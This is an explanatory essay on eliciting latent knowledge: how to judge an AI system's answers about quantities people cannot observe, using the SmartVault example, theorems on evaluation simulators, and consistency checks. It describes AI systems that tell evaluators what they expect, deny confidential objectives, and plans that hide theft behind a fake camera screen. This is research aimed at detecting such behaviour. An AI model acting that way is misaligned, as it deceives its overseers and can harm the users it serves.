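# Judging answers about a model's hidden variables when no ground truth is available

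## What the questions ask, and why there is no answer key

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a trained AI system to report what it has worked out about things people cannot observe for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, set out the problem in its first technical report in December 2021. Much of the work since then has gone into ways of training a system to report this knowledge. Judging the answers is a separate difficulty, because testing a training method requires checking whether the answers are right, and nobody has an answer key for the questions that matter most.

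### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system's core model takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate how good the forecasts look. Another model learns to predict those ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions with the best predicted rating.

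The ratings depend only on footage. One sequence of actions keeps the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. If the predicted footage looks the same for both, the search will not favor the plan that keeps the diamond.

Yet the forecasting model has to process the two plans differently. If it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because someone is about to put up a fake screen, its calculations must include the screen somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. The obvious step is to ask the model whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the people asking never learned how the tampering worked.

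In the terms used from here on, the forecasting model is the predictor, and the diamond's location is a hidden variable, a quantity that the questioner cannot observe. The question-answering system is whatever produces the "yes" or "no". Christiano and colleagues call it the reporter. They picture it as a second output attached to the predictor's network and say it shares all the computation used to work out what is happening. The judge is the person or model who decides whether to accept the answer.

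*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a hidden variable as one hidden from the party asking, and notes that the answering system may not observe it directly either, but may only be better at inferring it. In the paper's example, a drone streams data from its camera and its LiDAR (a laser range-finder) to a human operator. Both receive identical data, but the operator can't interpret the raw LiDAR points, so the drone's estimate of an object's size and distance may be much better.

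Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors, such as more cameras, are worthwhile but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough planner might defeat the extra sensors too. They also think the arrangement is already dangerous if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The same report does not formally define what it means for the predictor to "know" that the diamond has gone, but it lists signs that together make a strong case. The question has to concern something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the predictor's computation has to track that thing reliably, and this tracking has to be part of why the predictor's forecasts are accurate. The fake screen is a useful example because it meets all of these conditions, which leaves little room to argue that the predictor was merely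 unsure.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

To show what could go wrong with asking, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that B depends on A. Each variable comes with a table giving the probability of its possible values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it (its "parents"). Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

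P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and calculating the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the footage so far and the planned actions, calculates the probabilities of the remaining variables, and uses them to predict the future footage.

The human's net contains different variables from the predictor's. It might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. One can translate correctly from the predictor's variables to the human's by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the human's options its position falls under. A direct translator is a question-answering system that does this, putting the predictor's conclusions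 in human terms.

A human simulator carries over only what the human would see: the footage so far, the actions and the forecast footage. It then runs inference in the human's own net and outputs the conclusion a human would draw from that evidence.

In the fake screen example, suppose the human thinks that a successful theft has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, that a successful thief has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the footage looking normal, and that the footage always looks normal when nothing is stolen. On seeing normal footage, the human should put the probability that the diamond is still there at 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001), or about 99.99%. The human simulator does the same calculation and answers "yes". The direct translator answers "no", because the predictor's net includes the fake screen and places the diamond in the robber's pack.

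Christiano and colleagues also mention a version in which the screen later rips in view of the camera. The human simulator then switches its answer to "no", because a human watching would realise that there had been a theft. The direct translator's answer stays the same, because it depends on where the diamond is, and that has not changed between the two versions.

When the theft is obvious or the diamond is plainly safe, both systems give the same correct answer, so a judge who asks only about such cases can't tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" because a system could learn to imitate any procedure for marking answers, human or otherwise. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training on behaviour alone cannot rule out such a system. The original pair of terms is still in use; *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses it to introduce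 a new training method.

Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to be a mess of heuristics and different kinds of reasoning rather than a tidy Bayes net. But they argue that a predictor could work like a Bayes net at least some of the time, so a method that fails on that simple case isn't safe. They also see no reason why a messier predictor would make honest answers easier to get.

### Facts about the world and states inside the model

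Whether the diamond is in the vault is a fact about the world, and someone in the room with a jeweller's loupe could check it. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to questions like this, about objective properties of the outside world, and avoid claims about what the AI is "trying" to do.

Sometimes a fact of this sort can be checked later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. In September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet about one degree from its calculated position. But later confirmation is not guaranteed. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, includes among the hard cases a vault whose camera and controls have been replaced by a simulation good enough to fool people, leaving no connection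 to the real room. Nothing people did through those controls would show that anything was wrong. The diamond would still have a real location, but the people at the screen would have no way to find it out.

Other questions are about the model's own workings, such as what it is planning or whether it chose an action for the reason it gives. Researchers can record every number in a neural network as it runs, but they can't read these numbers, called activations, much as people can't read the drone's LiDAR points. An operator who doubts the drone's interpretation of its LiDAR can go and check the object with a tape measure. Researchers have no such independent check for a verbal description of activations, because nobody has ever observed what the numbers mean in words.

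In the 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Paul Christiano asked whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't. He proposed studying this with a language model that answers questions about French text for people who read only English. A commenter replied that activation vectors passed between networks would be a much harder subject than French. English speakers have some sense of how a grammar should work, can use shared Latin roots, and can write down explicit rules to test answers against. They have none of these aids with activation vectors, and even consistency checks are harder to think of. French is also more practical because experimenters can find out the right answers when they need them.

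In the exchange, Christiano was about as optimistic for activations as for French, though he granted that activations bring plenty of other problems. That disagreement was over whether honesty would carry over, so it doesn't affect the point about checking. We can hire someone who reads French, but nobody can read activations that way, and a second model that claims to translate them would itself need checking.

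### Truthful answers, honest answers and the labels used to mark them

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. One therefore compares a statement with the world to check truthfulness, and with the system's belief to check honesty.

Friedl and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let Y be the variable asked about and y the answer. The answer is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if y is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, given what it has observed. In symbols, for every other possible value ŷ,

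Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations)

where Pr_A stands for the probabilities in the system's model. If the system thinks rain slightly more likely than sunshine, "rain" is the honest answer, whatever the sky is doing.

Their example is a football referee ruling on an offside. His linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they flag wrongly and he follows them, his call is honest but false. A second referee is convinced that his linesmen, who never make a mistake, have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal is onside, he rules it offside, and his call is also honest but false. The first referee lacked information, while the second had all the information he needed but misjudged the people giving it to him. One could add a third referee, who has taken a bribe and rules against linesmen he believes. If they happen to be wrong, his call is true but dishonest.

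Checking an answer against the world, where that is possible, therefore tells a judge only whether the answer is true. A false answer may be a lie or a mistake. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic notes that it is easy to verify that a statement is false when the truth is known, but harder to show that the model knew better. The procedure in the post is to ask the question first in a neutral setting, treat the reply as what the model believes, and see whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Elsewhere, Anthropic argues similarly that if a model gives the right answer once it no longer has an incentive to lie, ignorance is a poor explanation for its earlier false answer. Both methods depend on the neutral answer being sincere, which is itself a judgement about something hidden. They also assume that models have beliefs, which is disputed.

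Evans and colleagues prefer to hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty. This doesn't require a theory of machine belief, and it closes a loophole where a system rewarded both for honesty and for saying something false could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Their position is sensible for statements that somebody can look up, but it helps much less with the diamond, where the judge doesn't know the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a system that is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right value will be truthful exactly when it is honest. But to use this result, a judge has to know that the system has that capability and information, which is hard to establish for a hidden variable.

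The labels that researchers use to mark answers need the same care. The ground truth is the actual value of the variable, such as the diamond's location. A reference standard is the best available procedure for labelling answers right or wrong, such as having a person study the footage, sending a guard to look in the vault, or asking a panel of experts. Reports of experiments often call both "ground truth", but Evans and colleagues say that nobody has full knowledge of what is true and that any mechanism for deciding it will make errors.

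In the SmartVault, errors in the reference standard bias the comparison as well as adding noise. If the standard is the judgment of a person watching the footage, the human simulator gets full marks when a fake screen hides the theft, because it gives the same answer the person would. The direct translator loses a mark for reporting the theft. This test would rank the two systems in the wrong order on exactly the cases that gave rise to the worry.

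### A measured gap between the answer and the inside

There is experimental evidence that a model's answers can fail to reflect information inside it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to say in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion followed. The 1,200 trials were built from 30 logical structures across 20 topics. The conclusion was valid in half of the trials, and in the other half a single change of meaning, such as a negation, made it invalid. The correct answers followed from how the puzzles were built, so the labels were unusually close to ground truth.

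The model answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored exactly 50%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property from a network's activations. They trained it on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid case scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Someone who read only the answers would have concluded that the model could not tell valid from invalid.

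Villuri and colleagues mostly argue against calling this hidden knowledge. Before a language model emits a word, it gives every candidate word a score. The gap between the scores for YES and NO ranked valid above invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe. But YES always scored higher than NO, so the model always answered YES. Moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the scores shrank to 0.008.

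Part of the probe's success also had nothing to do with logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe on the same model still reached 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sound less plausible. Conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles provide better evidence. On these, the probe reached only 0.592 without the premises but 0.915 with them, so the model was doing something with the premises that was not reflected in its YES answer.

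The small model had a badly placed threshold. It wasn't a human simulator, because it wasn't imitating anyone's beliefs. The probe could recover the verdict only because the researchers had an answer key to train it on, and no such key exists for the SmartVault.

A separate experiment in the same study shows the effect of a poor answer key. The models wrote their own conclusions, and the researchers first marked these by keyword overlap. Probes of the models' internal states seemed to predict correctness, with an AUC of 0.856, but a crude baseline that used only visible features of the text, such as length and format, did as well, at 0.870. When two independent language models marked the answers under a stricter rubric, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. Under this rubric, the baseline's AUC for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818.

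## What success on checkable questions says about the rest

The simplest way to judge a question-answering system is to score it on questions whose answers people can check, then assume it does about as well on the others. People judge human experts in much the same way. The assumption is riskier for a system that reports hidden variables, because a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers to the questions people can check.

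### Christiano's translation experiment

The French experiment that Christiano proposed in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* tests the assumption in a setting where an answer key exists but the experimenters keep it out of training. It starts with a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text without a large set of translations. The questions about French sentences cover grammar, the literal meaning of words, and tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. The supervisors can check grammar in a textbook and meanings in a dictionary, but they can't check tone. They therefore train the model on grammar and meanings, then ask it about tone.

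The model must know something about tone, because it uses connotations to predict the next word. Christiano set out the situation as a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers about it | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means training has selected for that ability. The experiment tests whether a model that has the other five abilities also gains the sixth without being trained for it. Christiano took the idea from a talk by John Schulman, who suggested that models may generalize more easily when they only have to fill in a missing cell of such a grid.

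Bilingual speakers then grade the answers about tone, which nobody could do in the situation the experiment simulates. A low score on tone might only mean that tone is a harder subject than grammar. Christiano therefore prefers to test both models on the same subject, comparing one that received supervision on it with one that did not. The training and test data could also differ in language (training on German and Spanish, testing on French) or reading level (training on texts up to eighth grade, testing on college texts).

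Machine learning usually generalizes better from more varied examples, so an experimenter who wanted a good result might use a thousand categories. Christiano wants three to five, because the case he cares about has only a few. The first category holds questions that people answer quickly, and the second holds questions that take careful thought. The third holds questions where careful people make mistakes that a really thorough analysis catches, and the last holds questions that people never get right. The system has only a few jumps to make from one category to the next, and it has to make the last one without supervision.

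A model can fail on a new subject because it lacks knowledge of the subject, or because its answers don't reflect the knowledge it has. Christiano picks subjects that the model already uses to predict text, which mostly rules out the first explanation. For the same reason, if today's models fail this test, he is sceptical that future models will pass just because they are smarter.

He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He also guessed that supervision on two categories would not be enough unless the supervisors penalised implausible answers about the held-out one. His biggest worry about the analogy was that honest answers to questions about French are close to text the model saw in training, while convincing nonsense about French is not, which would make honesty easier to learn here than on tasks that no human understands. A program that plays StarCraft and explains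 the game, without ever having read about it, would be a better test. He was less worried about whether the line between grammar and tone resembles the one between questions people can and can't answer.

A good result would not rule out human simulation in later systems. Christiano did not expect models at GPT-3's level to adopt a policy of telling people what they want to hear, and thought they would fail for more mundane reasons first. If these models generalized well, he would see that policy as the main remaining reason for pessimism.

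### What a perfect score is evidence of

Suppose a direct translator, attached to a predictor that is always right, and a human simulator each answer 1,000 checkable questions. Both score 100%. If the questions are a random sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence that each has an error rate below about 0.3%, but only on questions of the same kind.

Suppose both systems are then tested on 100 tampering cases, and the footage fools people in 90 of them. The human simulator answers as people would, so it gets 10 right, while the direct translator gets all 100 right.

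Both systems were certain to pass the 1,000 questions, so by Bayes' rule, passing doesn't change a judge's odds on which system was tested. A judge who started at 50:50 should still expect a score of 55% on the tampering cases (the average of 10% and 100%), however many more checkable questions the system gets right.

Suppose 3% of the labels on the checkable questions are wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because the labellers always mistake a certain glass replica for the diamond. The human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 970. Training that rewards matching the labels would favour the human simulator, and so would a judge who chose the system with the higher score. If the 3% were random slips, the human simulator could not predict them, and both systems would score about 97%.

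| Test | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checkable questions, all labels right | 100% | 100% |
| The same, 3% of labels predictably wrong | 97% | 100% |
| The same, 3% of labels randomly wrong | 97% | 97% |
| 100 tampering cases, marked against the truth | 100% | 10% |
| 100 tampering cases, marked by the people watching | 10% | 100% |

### Two theorems about feedback

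Friedl and colleagues prove general results that cover both the predictable mistakes and the perfect labels in this example. They use a causal influence diagram to describe training. This is a Bayes net with two extra types of node. Circles are ordinary variables, squares are decisions, and diamonds are the score the decision-maker tries to maximise. An arrow into a square means the decision-maker sees that variable before choosing.

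In the main example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to each of them. But the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward they give cannot depend on it directly, and no arrow can run from sunshine to the diamond that represents the reward.

A change in circumstances is represented by a change to the probabilities in the diagram. For example, the reports might start to come from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable if it chooses the best policy under every such change. They also use two versions of the diagram, one for the world as it is and one for the world as the system believes it to be, and define honesty in terms of the second.

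The evaluator has a node too, E, whose value is the answer that the evaluator thinks is right. The system earns 1 if its answer matches E and 0 if it does not. If Y is the variable asked about, the evaluator makes a learnable mistake when, for some question in training,

argmax_y Pr(E = y | observations) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | observations)

where argmax_y picks out the most probable value and the observations are the system's. In other words, the best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from the best guess about what is true.

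Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator. The system is rewarded for matching E, so when the guesses for E and Y differ, its best policy is to give the evaluator's answer. By an earlier theorem in the paper, a system this capable also has the right belief about Y, so in these cases it gives an answer it does not believe.

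An evaluator that never makes mistakes creates an incentive to answer truthfully. In the paper's football example, a referee's pay depends on how many of his calls a perfect video review confirms, so he does best by calling what he believes happened. Random mistakes by the evaluator need not remove this incentive, because the truth can still be the best guess about what the evaluator will say.

Theorem 5.2 covers feedback that is perfect throughout training, from an evaluator who would still make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. For example, an engineer might label every ordinary piece of code correctly but miss subtle flaws in code written to fool people. On the training data, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator thinks" lead to the same behaviour. A system that always follows the second rule would earn full marks in training and then give false answers about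 code whose flaws the engineer would miss. If the training procedure may produce any system that earns full marks, it may produce this one.

Friedl and colleagues contrast the problem with auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what they think the object is worth. This works because the winner receives the object. A question-answering system in use may get no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training to situations where honesty isn't rewarded.

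### What the theorems assume and what they leave open

These results assume that the developers and the system share one set of variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. The first assumption leaves out part of the SmartVault problem, where the predictor and the human use different variables. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, and it holds for almost all diagrams of this type.

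Theorem 5.2 depends most on the assumption that training is indifferent between capable systems. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Anyone who accepts this about the direct translator and the human simulator has already accepted most of the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution would need something other than feedback on behaviour to favour the honest system. Developers might base some feedback on the system's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work, or have reason to think that training tends towards honest systems anyway.

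Neither theorem establishes how likely a dishonest system is in practice. The proof of Theorem 5.2 constructs one bad system that training cannot rule out, and the result would be the same whether training produced such systems once in a million runs or nearly every time. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks learn simpler functions first. If direct translation is much simpler to learn than simulating a human, training might usually produce it, but which is simpler in a large model is an open question. Theorem 5.1 covers every robustly capable system, but this is an idealized system that never misses any available reward. A real network trained on labels with 3% predictable mistakes might not learn those mistakes, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

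### Students that outperform their teachers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained large language models on labels from smaller ones, a setup they called weak-to-strong generalization. The smaller models, or teachers, had been trained for the task but still made mistakes. An ideal student in the sense of Theorem 5.1 would have copied every mistake it could predict. Yet the students could outperform their teachers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70% and ends up at 75%. The paper examines complementary knowledge as a possible explanation, since the student may already have knowledge that the teacher lacks.

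*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* recounts that students avoided some of their teachers' errors but not all of them. Burns and colleagues also tried giving students unsupervised training related to the task before showing them the teacher's labels, and this reliably brought them closer to the accuracy they could reach with true labels. One explanation is that when a student already has a clear concept of the task, the truth is easier to learn than the truth plus a list of the teacher's mistakes.

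That explanation is less reassuring when the mistakes follow a simple rule. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a gender-prediction task at which pretrained models do far better than people. The human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set and 53.8% on the training set. Prompting a model with these labels failed to bring out its full ability. The SmartVault is more like this case than like a teacher with scattered errors, because a good fake screen leads everyone who watches the footage to the same wrong answer.

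### From easy questions to hard ones

A judge could avoid wrong labels by training only on questions easy enough to label correctly. Early results were mixed. In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found the same year that language models trained on easy problems did not necessarily improve on harder ones. Reward models, which score other models' answers, could improve.

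Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that part of the confusion came from using human opinions of what is hard. They estimated difficulty from the records of thousands of language models on six sets of questions, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a correct answer is

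P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of getting it right. The researchers fitted these values to the data, sorted each set of questions into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest, trained models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They used seven models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters.

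Training helped most on bins close to the training bin. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and at large gaps some models did worse than they had with no training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from about the middle of the scale. Results also varied by question set and model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the benefit carried over moderately well to other bins for Qwen models, while Llama models showed no improvement on most bins.

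These results measure accuracy but provide much less evidence about honesty. The hardest bins contain questions that most models get wrong, so a poor score there may mean only that the model doesn't know the answers. Christiano's design avoids this problem by testing the model on subjects it already understands. The bins also don't sort questions by how easily people can check them. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models had little or no correlation with most human measures of difficulty. The highest correlation they found was 0.56, for answer length in one set of maths problems. A judge needs to know what happens on questions that people can't check, and some of those could be easy for a model.

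Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, addressed that concern more directly. They used easy tasks, or no labels at all, to get true-or-false judgements from a model, then tested the methods on data with complications that real problems are likely to have. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would learn to recognise truth in general.

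In one test, the researchers showed a model correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to the chosen solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually changed it by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the methods are more likely to pick up agreement because it is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Another test used political claims labelled for both correctness and political leaning. When the model was asked whether each claim was correct, every method except one group of combined probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness.

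The easy-to-hard probe did well on one realistic task, ranking safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached an AUC of 0.87. When 99% or more of the training examples were safe, no other method got above 0.75, but this imbalance didn't affect the probe because it had learned only from number comparisons. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach reached only 0.67. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference fits the view that larger models generalize better.

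Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political value statements, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8, but all of the easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods were about as confident on the politics. Even methods that did well on checkable questions therefore did not signal, through lower confidence, when a question had no agreed answer. The researchers call this kind of danger silent failure, meaning that an inadequate method may go unnoticed on a task that nobody can mark until it fails catastrophically. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and they acknowledge that some of their mixtures of data are artificial.

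### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Honesty has carried over much further in at least one experiment. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model's answer was wrong in half of these exchanges, but when the user asked whether it was true, the model always replied honestly. They then gave the trained model a different kind of task, lasting 20 to 150 turns, with a secret objective alongside the user's request. In one task, the model helped to plan a day trip while arranging to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. They instructed it to keep the objective strictly confidential.

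When the researchers asked directly about hidden objectives, the retrained model almost always confessed if it had one, with an average F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the questioning caught with the share of confessions that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) The original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. False confessions occurred in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

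The training examples had nothing to do with secret objectives, so this type of question was very different from those the model was trained on. The result is also evidence against human simulation in this case, because a questioner who had seen only an apparently helpful assistant would expect "no", and the model said "yes".

However, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it, whereas a direct translator in the SmartVault has to put the predictor's internal calculations into human terms. The model also confessed to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and its success rates on the secret objectives ranged from 45% to 100%. Finding out what had actually happened would require a different question. Questions about harm worked worst, partly because some of the objectives were not obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues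 suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful. The retrained model was just as likely as before to carry out the secret objective.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) takes a different approach to faulty feedback. Each training example comes with a description of the evaluator who will mark it, including that evaluator's faults. In use, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. The method could work even if training produces what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, provided the system can simulate a better evaluator than any used in training.

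In one of the paper's two experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters had to mark a user's answer to a single-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and approving it earned s points, where s, the evaluator's suggestibility, varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The prompt gave s as a percentage. For the test, the researchers set the percentage to zero, a value that never appeared in training.

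Models trained this way wrongly approved 21.6% of incorrect answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the description and 47.6% for models trained with randomly shuffled descriptions. Their average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4% for the other two groups. Moving to an ideal evaluator only required the models to continue a pattern they had partly seen, because the evaluators in training already rewarded truth more than flattery whenever s was below 1.

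In the other experiment, researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing, with a label on each example describing the slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. Another model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training examples had no labels. The same model scored 82.0% without any slanted training, so the labels prevented only part of the bias. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training examples, and the researchers treat the scores as showing only the direction of the effect, not its size.

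The averages in the addition experiment combine two different outcomes. The researchers trained nine models with the description, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Six learned to take account of the evaluator's suggestibility, while three kept approving wrong answers. The researchers could tell the two groups apart because they knew the correct sums. They also used a held-out level of suggestibility, s = 0.25, to choose which version of each model to keep, which presumably required the correct sums too. If the questions were about a hidden variable, a judge would have no known answers with which to identify the three models that had failed.

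## Consistency checks

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a system answers that the diamond was in the vault at noon and later answers that a robber had it then, at least one answer is false. In a consistency check, the tester writes several related questions, collects the answers separately, and tests them against a rule that the true answers must obey.

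Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put this formally. Let f be the system and x₁, x₂, … the questions. P is a relation between the questions that people can verify, and Q is a relation that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds. The system is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

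For example, if one question is the negation of another, the probabilities that the system assigns to them should add up to 1. A single violation proves that the system has made a mistake, but it can pass any number of these checks and still be wrong.

| Rule | Questions about the vault | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is the diamond in the vault? Is it anywhere else? | The probabilities add up to 1 |
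| Paraphrase | Is the diamond in the vault? Does the vault contain the diamond? | The probabilities are equal |
| Conjunction | Is the diamond in the vault (0.9)? Is the camera working (0.8)? Are both true? | The last probability is between 0.7 and 0.8 |
| Transitivity | Did the lights fail before the door opened? Did the door open before the screen went up? Did the lights fail before the screen went up? | Two answers of "yes" require a third |
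| Agreement with a checkable fact | Did the thief leave by the door at noon? | If the lock's log shows that the door stayed shut at noon, the answer is "no" |

The range for the conjunction comes from a general rule:

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If A happens 90% of the time and B happens 80% of the time, the probability that both happen must be between 0.7 and 0.8. It can't exceed 0.8 because both can't happen more often than B does. It can't be below 0.7 because A fails to happen 10% of the time and B 20%, so at least one fails to happen at most 30% of the time.

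Negation, paraphrase, conjunction and transitivity checks only compare a model's answers with each other, so a failure doesn't show which answer is wrong. A log of the model's activity can show this, provided that the model hasn't altered the log.

The answers need to come from separate conversations, because a system that sees a question beside its negation can work out one probability and subtract it from 1. Testers also have to allow for chance, since language models often answer the same question slightly differently each time. When Fluri and colleagues asked a model each question four times in identical wording, chance variation accounted for less than 20% of the serious failures they had found with paraphrases.

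### Putting a price on inconsistency

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation. If the system bets at those odds, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1.00 if the claim is true, and 0.40 for a ticket worth 1.00 if the claim is false. A trader who sells it both tickets collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the trader pays out 1.00 and gains 0.10 either way. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the trader would profit by buying both tickets from the system instead.

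The trader can profit without knowing anything about the claim, and the profit provides no information about it. The right probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.1 and 0.9.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn the trader's guaranteed profit into a general measure. They treat the system's probabilities as prices in an automated market where payments depend on the logarithms of the prices. If p is the probability of a claim and q the probability of its negation, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

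V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 0.7 and 0.4, V is about 0.011, which only just fails, because Paleka and colleagues count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure. The logarithms make V larger for the same error when a probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their V is about 0.057. The same method works for all ten rules Paleka and colleagues use, so a tester can add up violations of different rules in the same unit.

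### Mistakes that checks have found

Chess engines play better than any human, so people can't reliably say whether an engine has judged a position correctly. But if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero on 200,000 such positions, which it scored from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

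Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that evolved positions to make the engine contradict itself found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random questions may therefore be a poor guide to how a system behaves on inputs that a planner or a thief has selected.

Fluri and colleagues also asked two language models for forecasts and scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1. These are the shares that scored above 0.2:

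| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity check applies to quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. The Bayes' rule check tests whether P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A). The models date from 2023, so the rates are of historical interest, but GPT-4 improved much less on the most complicated check than on the others.

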